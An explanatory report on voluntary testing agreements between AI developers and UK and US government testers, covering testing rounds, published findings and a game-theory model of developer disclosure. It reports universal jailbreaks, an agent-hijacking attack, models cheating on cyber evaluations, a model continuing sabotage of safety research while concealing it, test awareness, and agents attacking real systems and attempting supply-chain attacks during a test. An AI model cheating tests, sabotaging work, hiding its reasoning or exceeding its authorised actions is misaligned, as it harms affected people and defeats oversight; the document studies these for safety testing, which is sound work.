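# Repeated Testing Agreements Between AI Developers and Governments: Disclosure or Regulatory Capture?

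## What are the testing agreements between AI developers and governments?

A testing agreement between an AI developer and a government lets a government organisation examine the company's AI models, usually before the public can use them. These agreements cover frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Developers are the companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a unit of the US Commerce Department that has been renamed twice. The US unit was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, and has since been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Developers mostly sign by choice, and those that sign work with the same testers again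 when their next model is ready.

### What testing before release is for

AI developers test their own models, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of UK AISI, makes the case for governments to test them too. Developers' tests followed no common standard, and most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies, where no outsider could verify the results. Some questions are also hard for a company to answer alone. For example, judging whether a model would really help someone build a chemical weapon requires knowing how people build such weapons, and much of that knowledge is secret.

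The founding paper set out four likely areas for early tests: abilities that criminals or attackers could misuse, harms to society such as manipulation, the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that might let a model escape human control. If a test finds a weakness before release, the developer can still fix it or hold the model back. The tests were also meant to benefit the government. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and ministers hoped its evaluations would give early warning.

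### Examination without a veto

A testing body can examine a model and advise the developer, but the developer decides whether to release it. The US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, is a regulator and can keep a drug off the market. The UK government wrote at the start that its institute is "not a regulator", that it has no responsibility for release decisions, and that its evaluations do not certify any system as safe. techUK (2024), a trade association for British technology companies, gave its members the same account a few months later.

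Governments have other ways to stop a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged that the department was most likely relying on export-control law, which the government had never before enforced to control access to an AI model. The department's power therefore probably came from that law rather than from any agreement Anthropic had signed with its testers. But the testers belong to the same department, and a developer has reason to consider that when deciding how much to show them.

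### The agreements from 2023 to May 2026

The British institute came first. On 2 November 2023, as an international AI safety summit closed at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's government turned a four-month-old taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* included a plan to test new models before and after release, and statements of support from the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from senior executives at Microsoft and Meta. These statements were not contracts, and the institute's founding paper provided for information-sharing only "on a voluntary basis".

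On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. They also provided for joint research on how to measure models' abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The two institutes had already agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute's blog.

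Both bodies changed their names in 2025. On 14 February Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better matched its focus on risks such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and fraud. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the renaming alongside a new agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. That agreement gave the government a second kind of relationship with a company whose models it tests. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as "pro-innovation"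 and "pro-science".

The British arrangements kept growing under the new name. By September 2025, UK AISI had "ongoing" voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes their purposes as improving governments' understanding of AI's risks and helping the developers make their systems more secure. In December 2025, the institute added a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

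On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is more specific than the 2024 announcement. The agreements cover research and the evaluation of models before and after release. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. Experts from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

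In the same announcement, NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to align them with the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say what had changed for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Microsoft signed an agreement with the British government in the same week. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes both of its deals. The American deal includes work with shared datasets and methods on adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately probe a system for misuse and failure. The British deal covers ways to evaluate high-risk abilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots respond to users in sensitive situations. Microsoft argued that the science of evaluation needs "sustained collaboration" and that one-off testing is not enough.

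### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave the security agencies a role in testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

They had to create a classified process to measure how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

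They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

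The framework allows the government at most thirty days of access, so a developer that offers three days still complies. That period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so a model with alarming knowledge of biology but ordinary hacking skills would not be covered. The government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

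The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model, and that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. The agencies have not published the framework they produced in August 2026.

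The order left CAISI with a smaller role in this process than one might expect. NIST's director has a consulting role, and the classified benchmark belongs to the NSA. NIST's page on the body, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes its task as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading *unclassified* evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. Two groups may therefore test the same model from a developer in the United States.

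### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, listed the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, by then part of SpaceX. The four commitments, as set out by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, are these:

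- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and use, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and sees that repairs happen.

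The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open making the steps law later. It had no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which is why CAISSI has an extra S. The new name was in the news by 12 October (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

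The accord differs from the testing agreements because none of its four commitments gives a government tester access to a model. Instead, the company hires an auditor to do the outside check. The parties also differ, as the table shows. A dash means that the NIST and UK AISI announcements mention no such arrangement.

| Company | US access agreement | UK arrangement | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
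| OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Voluntary collaboration | Yes |
| Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | Voluntary collaboration | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Research memorandum, December 2025 | Yes (Google) |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | May 2026 | No |
| xAI | May 2026 | – | Yes |
| Meta | – | – | Yes |
| Nvidia | – | – | Yes |

### Which documents are public

Executive Order 14409 is public, and Trump posted the accord on social media. The access agreements, which govern the actual tests, are less public. For the American ones, NIST issued press releases that summarise the terms but do not reproduce the documents. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* is four sentences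 long, and the last refers readers to Microsoft's own post.

An outsider therefore cannot learn from these announcements how many days before release the testers get a model, whether they also see internal documents, whether a testing body may publish a finding that the developer dislikes, or what happens if a developer stops cooperating. These terms matter most in judging whether an agreement constrains the developer in practice.

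### The same parties at each release

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has repeatedly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its blog lists a joint British and American pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024, and another of OpenAI's o1, published a month later. In November 2025, UK AISI reported on three more Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in spring 2026, and one of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

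In the United States, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month if the count starts with the August 2024 memoranda. NIST did not break the figure down by company, but until that day it had announced agreements with only two developers.

Because testing is repeated, each side has reason to consider how its conduct in one round (one cycle of access, testing, feedback and release) will affect the next. A developer that hides a fault from its testers will face them again in the next round, and they may have discovered the fault by then. If a testing body embarrasses a developer, it will still need access to that developer's next model, which it usually has no legal power to demand.

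Testing agreements can involve two kinds of disclosure. In disclosure to the tester, a developer shares the model, versions of it without safeguards, known weaknesses and internal results with the testing body. In public disclosure, the developer or the testing body publishes information about a test, for instance in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. There can be much disclosure of one kind and little of the other. For example, CAISI's 40 evaluations included unreleased models that developers opened to government testers, but the public learned only that such tests had taken place.

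The question is whether this repeated relationship makes developers disclose reliably to the testers and the public, or leads to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its overseer into serving the industry's interests instead of the public's.

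## What happens in a round of testing, and what has it uncovered?

A round begins when a developer tells a testing body that a new model is coming, and it ends when the developer releases the model or decides not to. The access agreements are not public, so outsiders have to piece together the steps in between from what the parties have written. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes the general routine, and developers' posts and system cards describe particular rounds.

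### Notice and preparation

The testers first need to know that a model exists. UK AISI looks for models likely to match or beat the best available, judging partly by the computing power used in training, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. The developer knows how much was used long before the testers do. If it gives notice late or not at all, the testers may not learn of the model until launch day. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that two companies would withhold new models from it.

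UK AISI does much of its work before a model arrives. Its staff design and review the tests and draft the results report, so that they can start testing as soon as they have access. They call this preregistration, after the scientific practice of fixing a study's method before collecting the data. Preregistration also makes it harder to change the method afterwards to suit the results. To limit leaks, the institute gives each main developer and each pre-release exercise a code name, and shares information only with staff who need it.

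### Versions of the model and levels of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded study of private evaluators, defines the three levels of access that researchers commonly use. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings. White-box access covers everything, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its training data and the documents from its development.

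In 2024, UK AISI asked for much more than black-box access. It wanted a "helpful-only" version of each model, trained not to refuse requests, as well as the release version. It also asked to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further on particular tasks. Testers use the helpful-only version to measure what the model can do, and the release version to measure how well the safeguards stop users from accessing those capabilities.

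Developers have granted much of this. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors used to detect misuse. It also switched off some protections so that testers could probe the others one at a time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar range of models, from unprotected to fully guarded. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

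The developer still chooses which version the testers get. It might hand over an early snapshot and continue training, or supply a helpful-only model that still doesn't show its full abilities. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the final model, but how closely they must resemble it is an open scientific question. Once the model is public, testers can run the same tests on it and compare the results. They would probably notice a large jump in ability, but a small one would be hard to interpret because ordinary last-minute training could also produce it.

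### Documents and time

UK AISI also asks for regular technical discussions with the developer's staff and for the results of the company's internal tests. Anthropic gave government testers details of how its safeguards were built, its policies on prohibited content, and a record of vulnerabilities it knew about. OpenAI shared its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. Testers can use this material to focus on the likely weak points.

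Documents are probably the easiest thing for a developer to withhold, because testers won't notice that a memo is missing if they don't know it exists. Testers can partly check for omissions by comparing their own results with the developer's. If the developer reports that its model is poor at some task and the testers find that it does well, they have reason to ask what else the developer measured. But this works only for results that the testers can reproduce, so it would not reveal an argument inside the company about whether the model was ready.

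Time matters as much as access. UK AISI's 2024 plan had three levels of testing, and a worrying result at one level would lead to the next:

- Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard tests add manual work, new attack strategies and some expert probing, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests rely on extensive expert work, sometimes including studies with human participants, and can take several weeks.

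The institute called this an ideal that it was still working towards. On these figures, following a worrying result through all three levels could take more than a month. A developer that supplies a model ten days before launch therefore rules out the most thorough tests without refusing any request. Someone who later reads only that "the government tested the model" will not know that the testers ran out of time.

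### Running the tests

Automated tests put large sets of questions to the model, and a second AI system marks the answers using rubrics written by experts. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a longer task. A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must break into a practice computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, probe the model by hand. The slowest method compares people who use the model with people who use only existing tools, such as a search engine, to see whether the model makes people better at a dangerous task.

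Testers also have information to protect. If a developer recorded their questions, it could train its next model to do well on them, and the test would lose its value. UK AISI therefore wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests. It also wants to share enough detail for a developer to fix a flaw without revealing its whole method.

Test results can be inaccurate even when a developer is fully open. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may also score below its ability, either on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or because testers limit its computing power too tightly. The institute showed in mid-2026 that raising the usual limits changes which tasks an agent can solve.

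### From the report to the release

The testers then report to the developer. Publishing the findings is a separate decision. The developer reproduces each flaw, judges how serious it is and changes the system. At this stage the developer can conceal how much it has repaired. It may have blocked only the example in the report without fixing the underlying weakness. The testers can check by attacking the repaired system, provided they get the version the public will use.

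UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests. This one took six hours of expert work to develop and succeeded on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then made several changes, but it wrote in the system card that UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards because of a configuration problem in the version it was given. OpenAI also said that the launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI had verified from other outside testers' attacks.

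Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI supplied the wrong configuration deliberately. Either way, the testers knew that the safeguards had failed but could not tell whether the repair had worked, and OpenAI still released the model.

### The joint tests of 2024

UK AISI said in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. It and its American counterpart jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 late that year. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises the o1 tests and the findings in each area, and a longer technical report accompanies it. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, but UK AISI did not publish its account of the pre-release tests until 18 December, so the public could use the model for almost two weeks before reading the findings.

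Each of these exercises centred on a single model and its launch. In 2025 testing became more continuous, and much of it shifted from assessing what a model could do to assessing how well its safeguards worked.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

CAISI's best-known finding concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand how the system was built, and they later attacked the released product. In July 2025 they found two new security flaws. They first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further analysis they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and got past those protections in about half of their attempts.

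In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used this flaw to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Because CAISI was attacking the released system, the case is better evidence for continued testing after launch than for testing before it.

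UK AISI worked with OpenAI on the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's models to develop biological weapons. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain parts of its monitoring system.

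According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full system was substantially stronger by the end. Getting past all of it now required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing such an attack would set off many alarms, which would probably get an ordinary user banned. OpenAI had switched off bans for UK AISI's testers. This made their search more efficient, but it also means they found some failures that a real attacker would have had much more trouble reaching.

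Anthropic's collaboration centred on its Constitutional Classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations for attempts to misuse a model. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of them on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found vulnerabilities before and after the models' release. Anthropic patched some of these individually. It restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because it concluded that the attack exploited a whole class of weakness that a single patch would not fix.

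The restructuring is perhaps the year's most interesting result for judging these agreements, because a developer that wanted only the appearance of oversight could have just patched the one example. However, Anthropic did not say how many flaws the testers found, how often the attacks succeeded, or how the rebuilt system performed against the same testers.

The governments added little to these accounts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed that both companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and referred readers to the companies' posts for other details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same. AISI wrote in its review of the year that its biosecurity work with the two companies had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities".

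### What the tests of 2026 found

By the start of 2026, UK AISI had tested 30 models over two years, according to Hurel and colleagues. In December 2025, it reported that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. It also reported progress in safeguards. For some kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months apart from it. Computer Weekly reported that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

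After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, UK AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 over several rounds of attack and repair. Its testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policies, and could immediately see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI wrote in its July 2026 system card that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse "in all rounds thus far", often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

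OpenAI nonetheless judged the safeguards sufficient for a general release. It argued that they work in layers, so an attacker who gets past one may still face another or lose the account. Real attackers also do not get to read the monitor's reasoning. But after a series of repairs, the testers still expected to break the system again. That is a weaker result than OpenAI reported in 2025, when attacks became markedly harder as the work went on, though the two cases are not directly comparable because the 2025 work concerned biological misuse and this work concerned cyber misuse.

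UK AISI also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, would sabotage AI safety research when nobody was trying to misuse it. Sabotage here means deliberately doing poor work as a research assistant. The institute found no confirmed case when the model worked normally. In a second test, the model took over partway through a task where sabotage had already begun. It actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, the same rate as GPT-5.5, and in 76% of those cases it reasoned about the sabotage without mentioning it to the user. Sol also tried to cheat in 12% of runs in the cyber capability tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5.

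Sol might behave differently in ordinary use than it did in these tests, because it showed signs of knowing that it was being tested in 3.2% of runs in the first sabotage test and 9% in the second. The developer also let UK AISI read Sol's full reasoning, which it had not done for GPT-5.5 in an earlier round. This makes it harder to tell whether the model improved on measures that depend on that access.

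Less detail is public about the American tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has sections on CAISI's tests of the model's biological and cyber abilities. The evaluations of individual models that NIST listed as news in 2026 were of Chinese models.

CAISI did play a part in the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, which the Commerce Department's order took off the market in June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but still trained a new classifier. It said the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily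 strong.

Another company, rather than a government tester, found the flaw, and the order came three days after the model's release. Anthropic then promised government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to provide staff to work alongside the evaluators. The government had just shown that it could stop a release, so these promises are poor evidence of what a purely voluntary relationship produces.

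That summer, a UK AISI cyber evaluation went wrong. The institute had given AI agents internet access for the test, which began on 25 July, and in a small number of runs they acted against real systems and people. UK AISI told OpenAI about this on 3 August. It had identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. UK AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on.

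AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute responded by pausing its riskiest cyber tests, tightening its controls on internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. OpenAI said in August that it would give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work. This is sensible after such an incident, but it also gives a developer some influence over how its testers operate.

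After the incident, Anthropic tried to measure the behaviour it had exposed. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 80% of simulated runs with Mythos 5 and about 30% with its successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour. It ran this comparison itself and did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, whose evaluation had revealed the problem, so UK AISI could not check the improvement before the model's release.

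Tests of OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, show why a second evaluation matters. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised tasks. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings may be correct, because a model can improve on average and get worse in one kind of situation. But someone who read only OpenAI's summary would not have expected UK AISI's finding.

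### Does sustained work find more than a single test?

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that continuing collaborations can yield more than one-off tests before release, and Anthropic wrote that they let outside teams find more complex vulnerabilities. This is plausible, because a team that already understands a system does not have to spend the first week learning how it works. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent depended on returning to two flaws that had looked harmless, and a team with a few days and a checklist might well not have gone back to them. Findings from one model can also help test later models. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure that they no longer worked.

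None of this shows how much the length of the relationship contributed. In the 2025 collaborations, the testers had more time than in a single test, but they also had unprotected models, internal documents and frequent conversations with the engineers. A new team with the same access and number of working hours might have found just as much. The models and safeguards also changed during the work, so a long list of flaws could partly reflect the number of new versions to test.

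Newcomers may sometimes have an advantage. People who have attacked the same safeguards for a year know where they broke last time and may keep looking there. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, although Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years. This is only one example, and Anthropic considered the flaw minor, but it is a reason not to rely on a single team. In its account of the 2025 work, Anthropic recommends combining expert government teams with public bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws and attract a wider variety of attacks.

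The choice of published cases also favours the companies' claim. Most of what is known comes from the developers and testers, who both benefit if the work looks useful. A flaw found and fixed in a day makes a better announcement than three weeks of testing that found nothing. The 2026 system cards are more credible here because OpenAI included a failed verification and safeguards that broke in every round. Still, outsiders cannot count the flaws that testers missed or the reports that developers set aside.

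A fair test of the claim would not be difficult to design. A developer could give its next model to two teams of similar skill, one that had tested earlier models and one that had not, with the same access and the same number of days. It could then compare the teams' findings and see what users and attackers found after release that both teams had missed. None of the published accounts of government testing includes such a comparison.

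## When does repetition make honesty pay for a developer?

Repeated testing may help testers through practice, but it could also change what a developer is willing to tell them. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1980s, mostly involving salesmen, cartels and polluters. Their models give fairly exact conditions under which expecting another round makes honesty worthwhile.

### Silence in a single round

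Suppose a developer and a testing body meet only once. The developer has run a safety test scored from 0 to 100. It can show the testers the result or withhold it, but it cannot fake it. A developer with a poor score would seem to be better off withholding it.

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed why keeping quiet may not help. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that whatever a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product. Testers can reason in the same way about developers. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every developer keeps quiet, the testers' best guess about each of them is 50, so any developer with a higher score gains by showing it. Those who stay silent then average 25, so everyone above 25 gains by disclosing too, and the average among the rest drops to 12.5. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible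 score has no reason to disclose. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, testers would not need a long relationship with developers to get the truth.

It works only if disclosure costs nothing and the testers know that the developer has a result to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) argues that company managers keep quiet about information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not harm the business itself, because shareholders cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

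The effect is large even when fairly few developers have skipped the test. Suppose one developer in four has not run it, and the testers cannot tell which. Developers that scored below 33 then do best by keeping quiet. They make up another quarter of all developers and have an average score of about 17, while the developers that ran no test would have averaged 50. The silent group therefore averages 33, so a developer that scored 20 looks better by staying silent than by reporting its score. If only one developer in a hundred had skipped the test, the cut-off for staying silent would fall to 9.

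Testers can assume that a large AI company has measured its new model's hacking ability, so the company will probably volunteer the result, because silence would look bad. Dye's argument predicts that the company will stay silent about things testers can't assume happened, such as an engineer once seeing the model do something alarming, or staff arguing about whether to release it. By the same logic, developers also have a reason to be vague about which tests they have run. A testing body can respond by asking for a complete list of tests before it asks for any results.

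Unravelling can also fail when the speaker does not know what the audience wants to hear, as *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses. A model's skill at finding software flaws might impress one official and frighten another. After the US Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, a developer could reasonably hesitate to report even an ability it was proud of.

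### A model of repeated rounds

Now let the two sides meet again at each release. A simple model of the developer's choice needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the developer finds a damaging fact in a given round.
- *c* is what it costs the developer to disclose that fact, for instance through repairs or a delayed release.
- *q* is the detection probability, the chance that the testers later find out about a fact the developer hid.
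- *b* is what the relationship is worth to the developer in each round. It includes free work by expert attackers, the right to tell customers that a government tested the model, and goodwill among officials.
- *d* is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the developer values the next round compared with the present one.

The testers keep working with the developer unless they catch it hiding something, in which case they end the relationship permanently.

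An honest developer gains *b* in every round and pays *c* in a share *p* of them, so it gains *b* − *pc* on average. Call the value of the whole relationship, present round included, *V*. It equals this round's gain plus the discounted value of being in the same position next round:

*V* = (*b* − *pc*) + *dV*, which gives *V* = (*b* − *pc*) / (1 − *d*).

Suppose the developer has just found a damaging fact. Hiding it saves *c* now. With probability *q* the testers find out, and the developer loses every round from the next one onwards, which is worth *dV* today. Honesty therefore pays if the saving is no greater than the expected loss:

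*c* ≤ *qdV* = *qd*(*b* − *pc*) / (1 − *d*).

The cost *c* appears on both sides, because a relationship in which honesty is expensive is also less worth keeping. Multiplying by 1 − *d* and collecting the terms in *c* gives the condition:

*c* ≤ *qdb* / (1 − *d* + *qdp*).

The limit on *c* comes from comparing honesty with hiding a single fact, but it also applies to a developer that plans to hide every damaging fact it finds. That developer's relationship with the government is worth *b* / (1 − *d* + *qdp*), which exceeds the honest developer's *V* only when *c* is above the limit.

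In the table, *b* is 1, so costs are in units of one round's benefit, and *p* is 0.2, so a damaging fact turns up in one round out of five. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI developers.

| Detection probability *q* | Discount factor *d* | Highest cost *c* at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

In the top row, the developer will accept a cost worth more than two rounds of benefits to stay honest. Cutting the detection probability to a tenth lowers this limit by about two thirds, and for an impatient developer it is about four fifths lower. Even with certain detection, the limit at *d* = 0.9 is only 3.21, and no amount of patience raises it above *b*/*p*, which is 5 here. If the cost is higher than that, the relationship costs an honest developer more than it brings in, and the developer would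 do better to avoid the testers altogether.

The same developer can be above the limit for one fact and below it for another, because *q* differs from fact to fact. A weak safeguard probably won't stay hidden for long once the public can attack the AI system, but an internal memo might. The model therefore predicts that developers will be more candid about jailbreaks than about doubts inside the company.

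For many faults, *c* is probably below zero. OpenAI fixed the flaw that the US testers found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and it was surely better off knowing about it. A developer doesn't need a threat to make it share a problem like that, so repetition matters for facts that would hurt the developer if it admitted them.

How much a disclosure hurts the developer also depends on who hears it. A fact disclosed to the testers stays with a few officials who have agreed to confidentiality, whereas a public disclosure reaches customers, competitors, attackers and lawyers. If telling the testers lowers the developer's payoff by 1 and telling the public lowers it by 4, the developer in the top row will tell the testers everything and the public nothing. Testers can also respond to dishonesty by ending their work with the company, while readers of a system card have no comparable relationship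 to end. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a situation closer to the public one, in which a patient player tells a series of opponents what it intends to do, and each opponent cares only about the present. Such opponents can distrust the next announcement, but they have no long-term cooperation to withdraw.

### The folk theorem

Honesty can last if the condition above holds, but it isn't guaranteed. This follows from the folk theorem, a result in game theory.

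Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a strong version of the folk theorem for two-player games repeated without end. If the players are patient enough, any feasible outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst result the other can force on it can persist as an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by departing from it alone. In the proof, a departure by one player triggers a punishment in which both hold each other's payoff down as far as they can for a fixed number of rounds before returning to normal.

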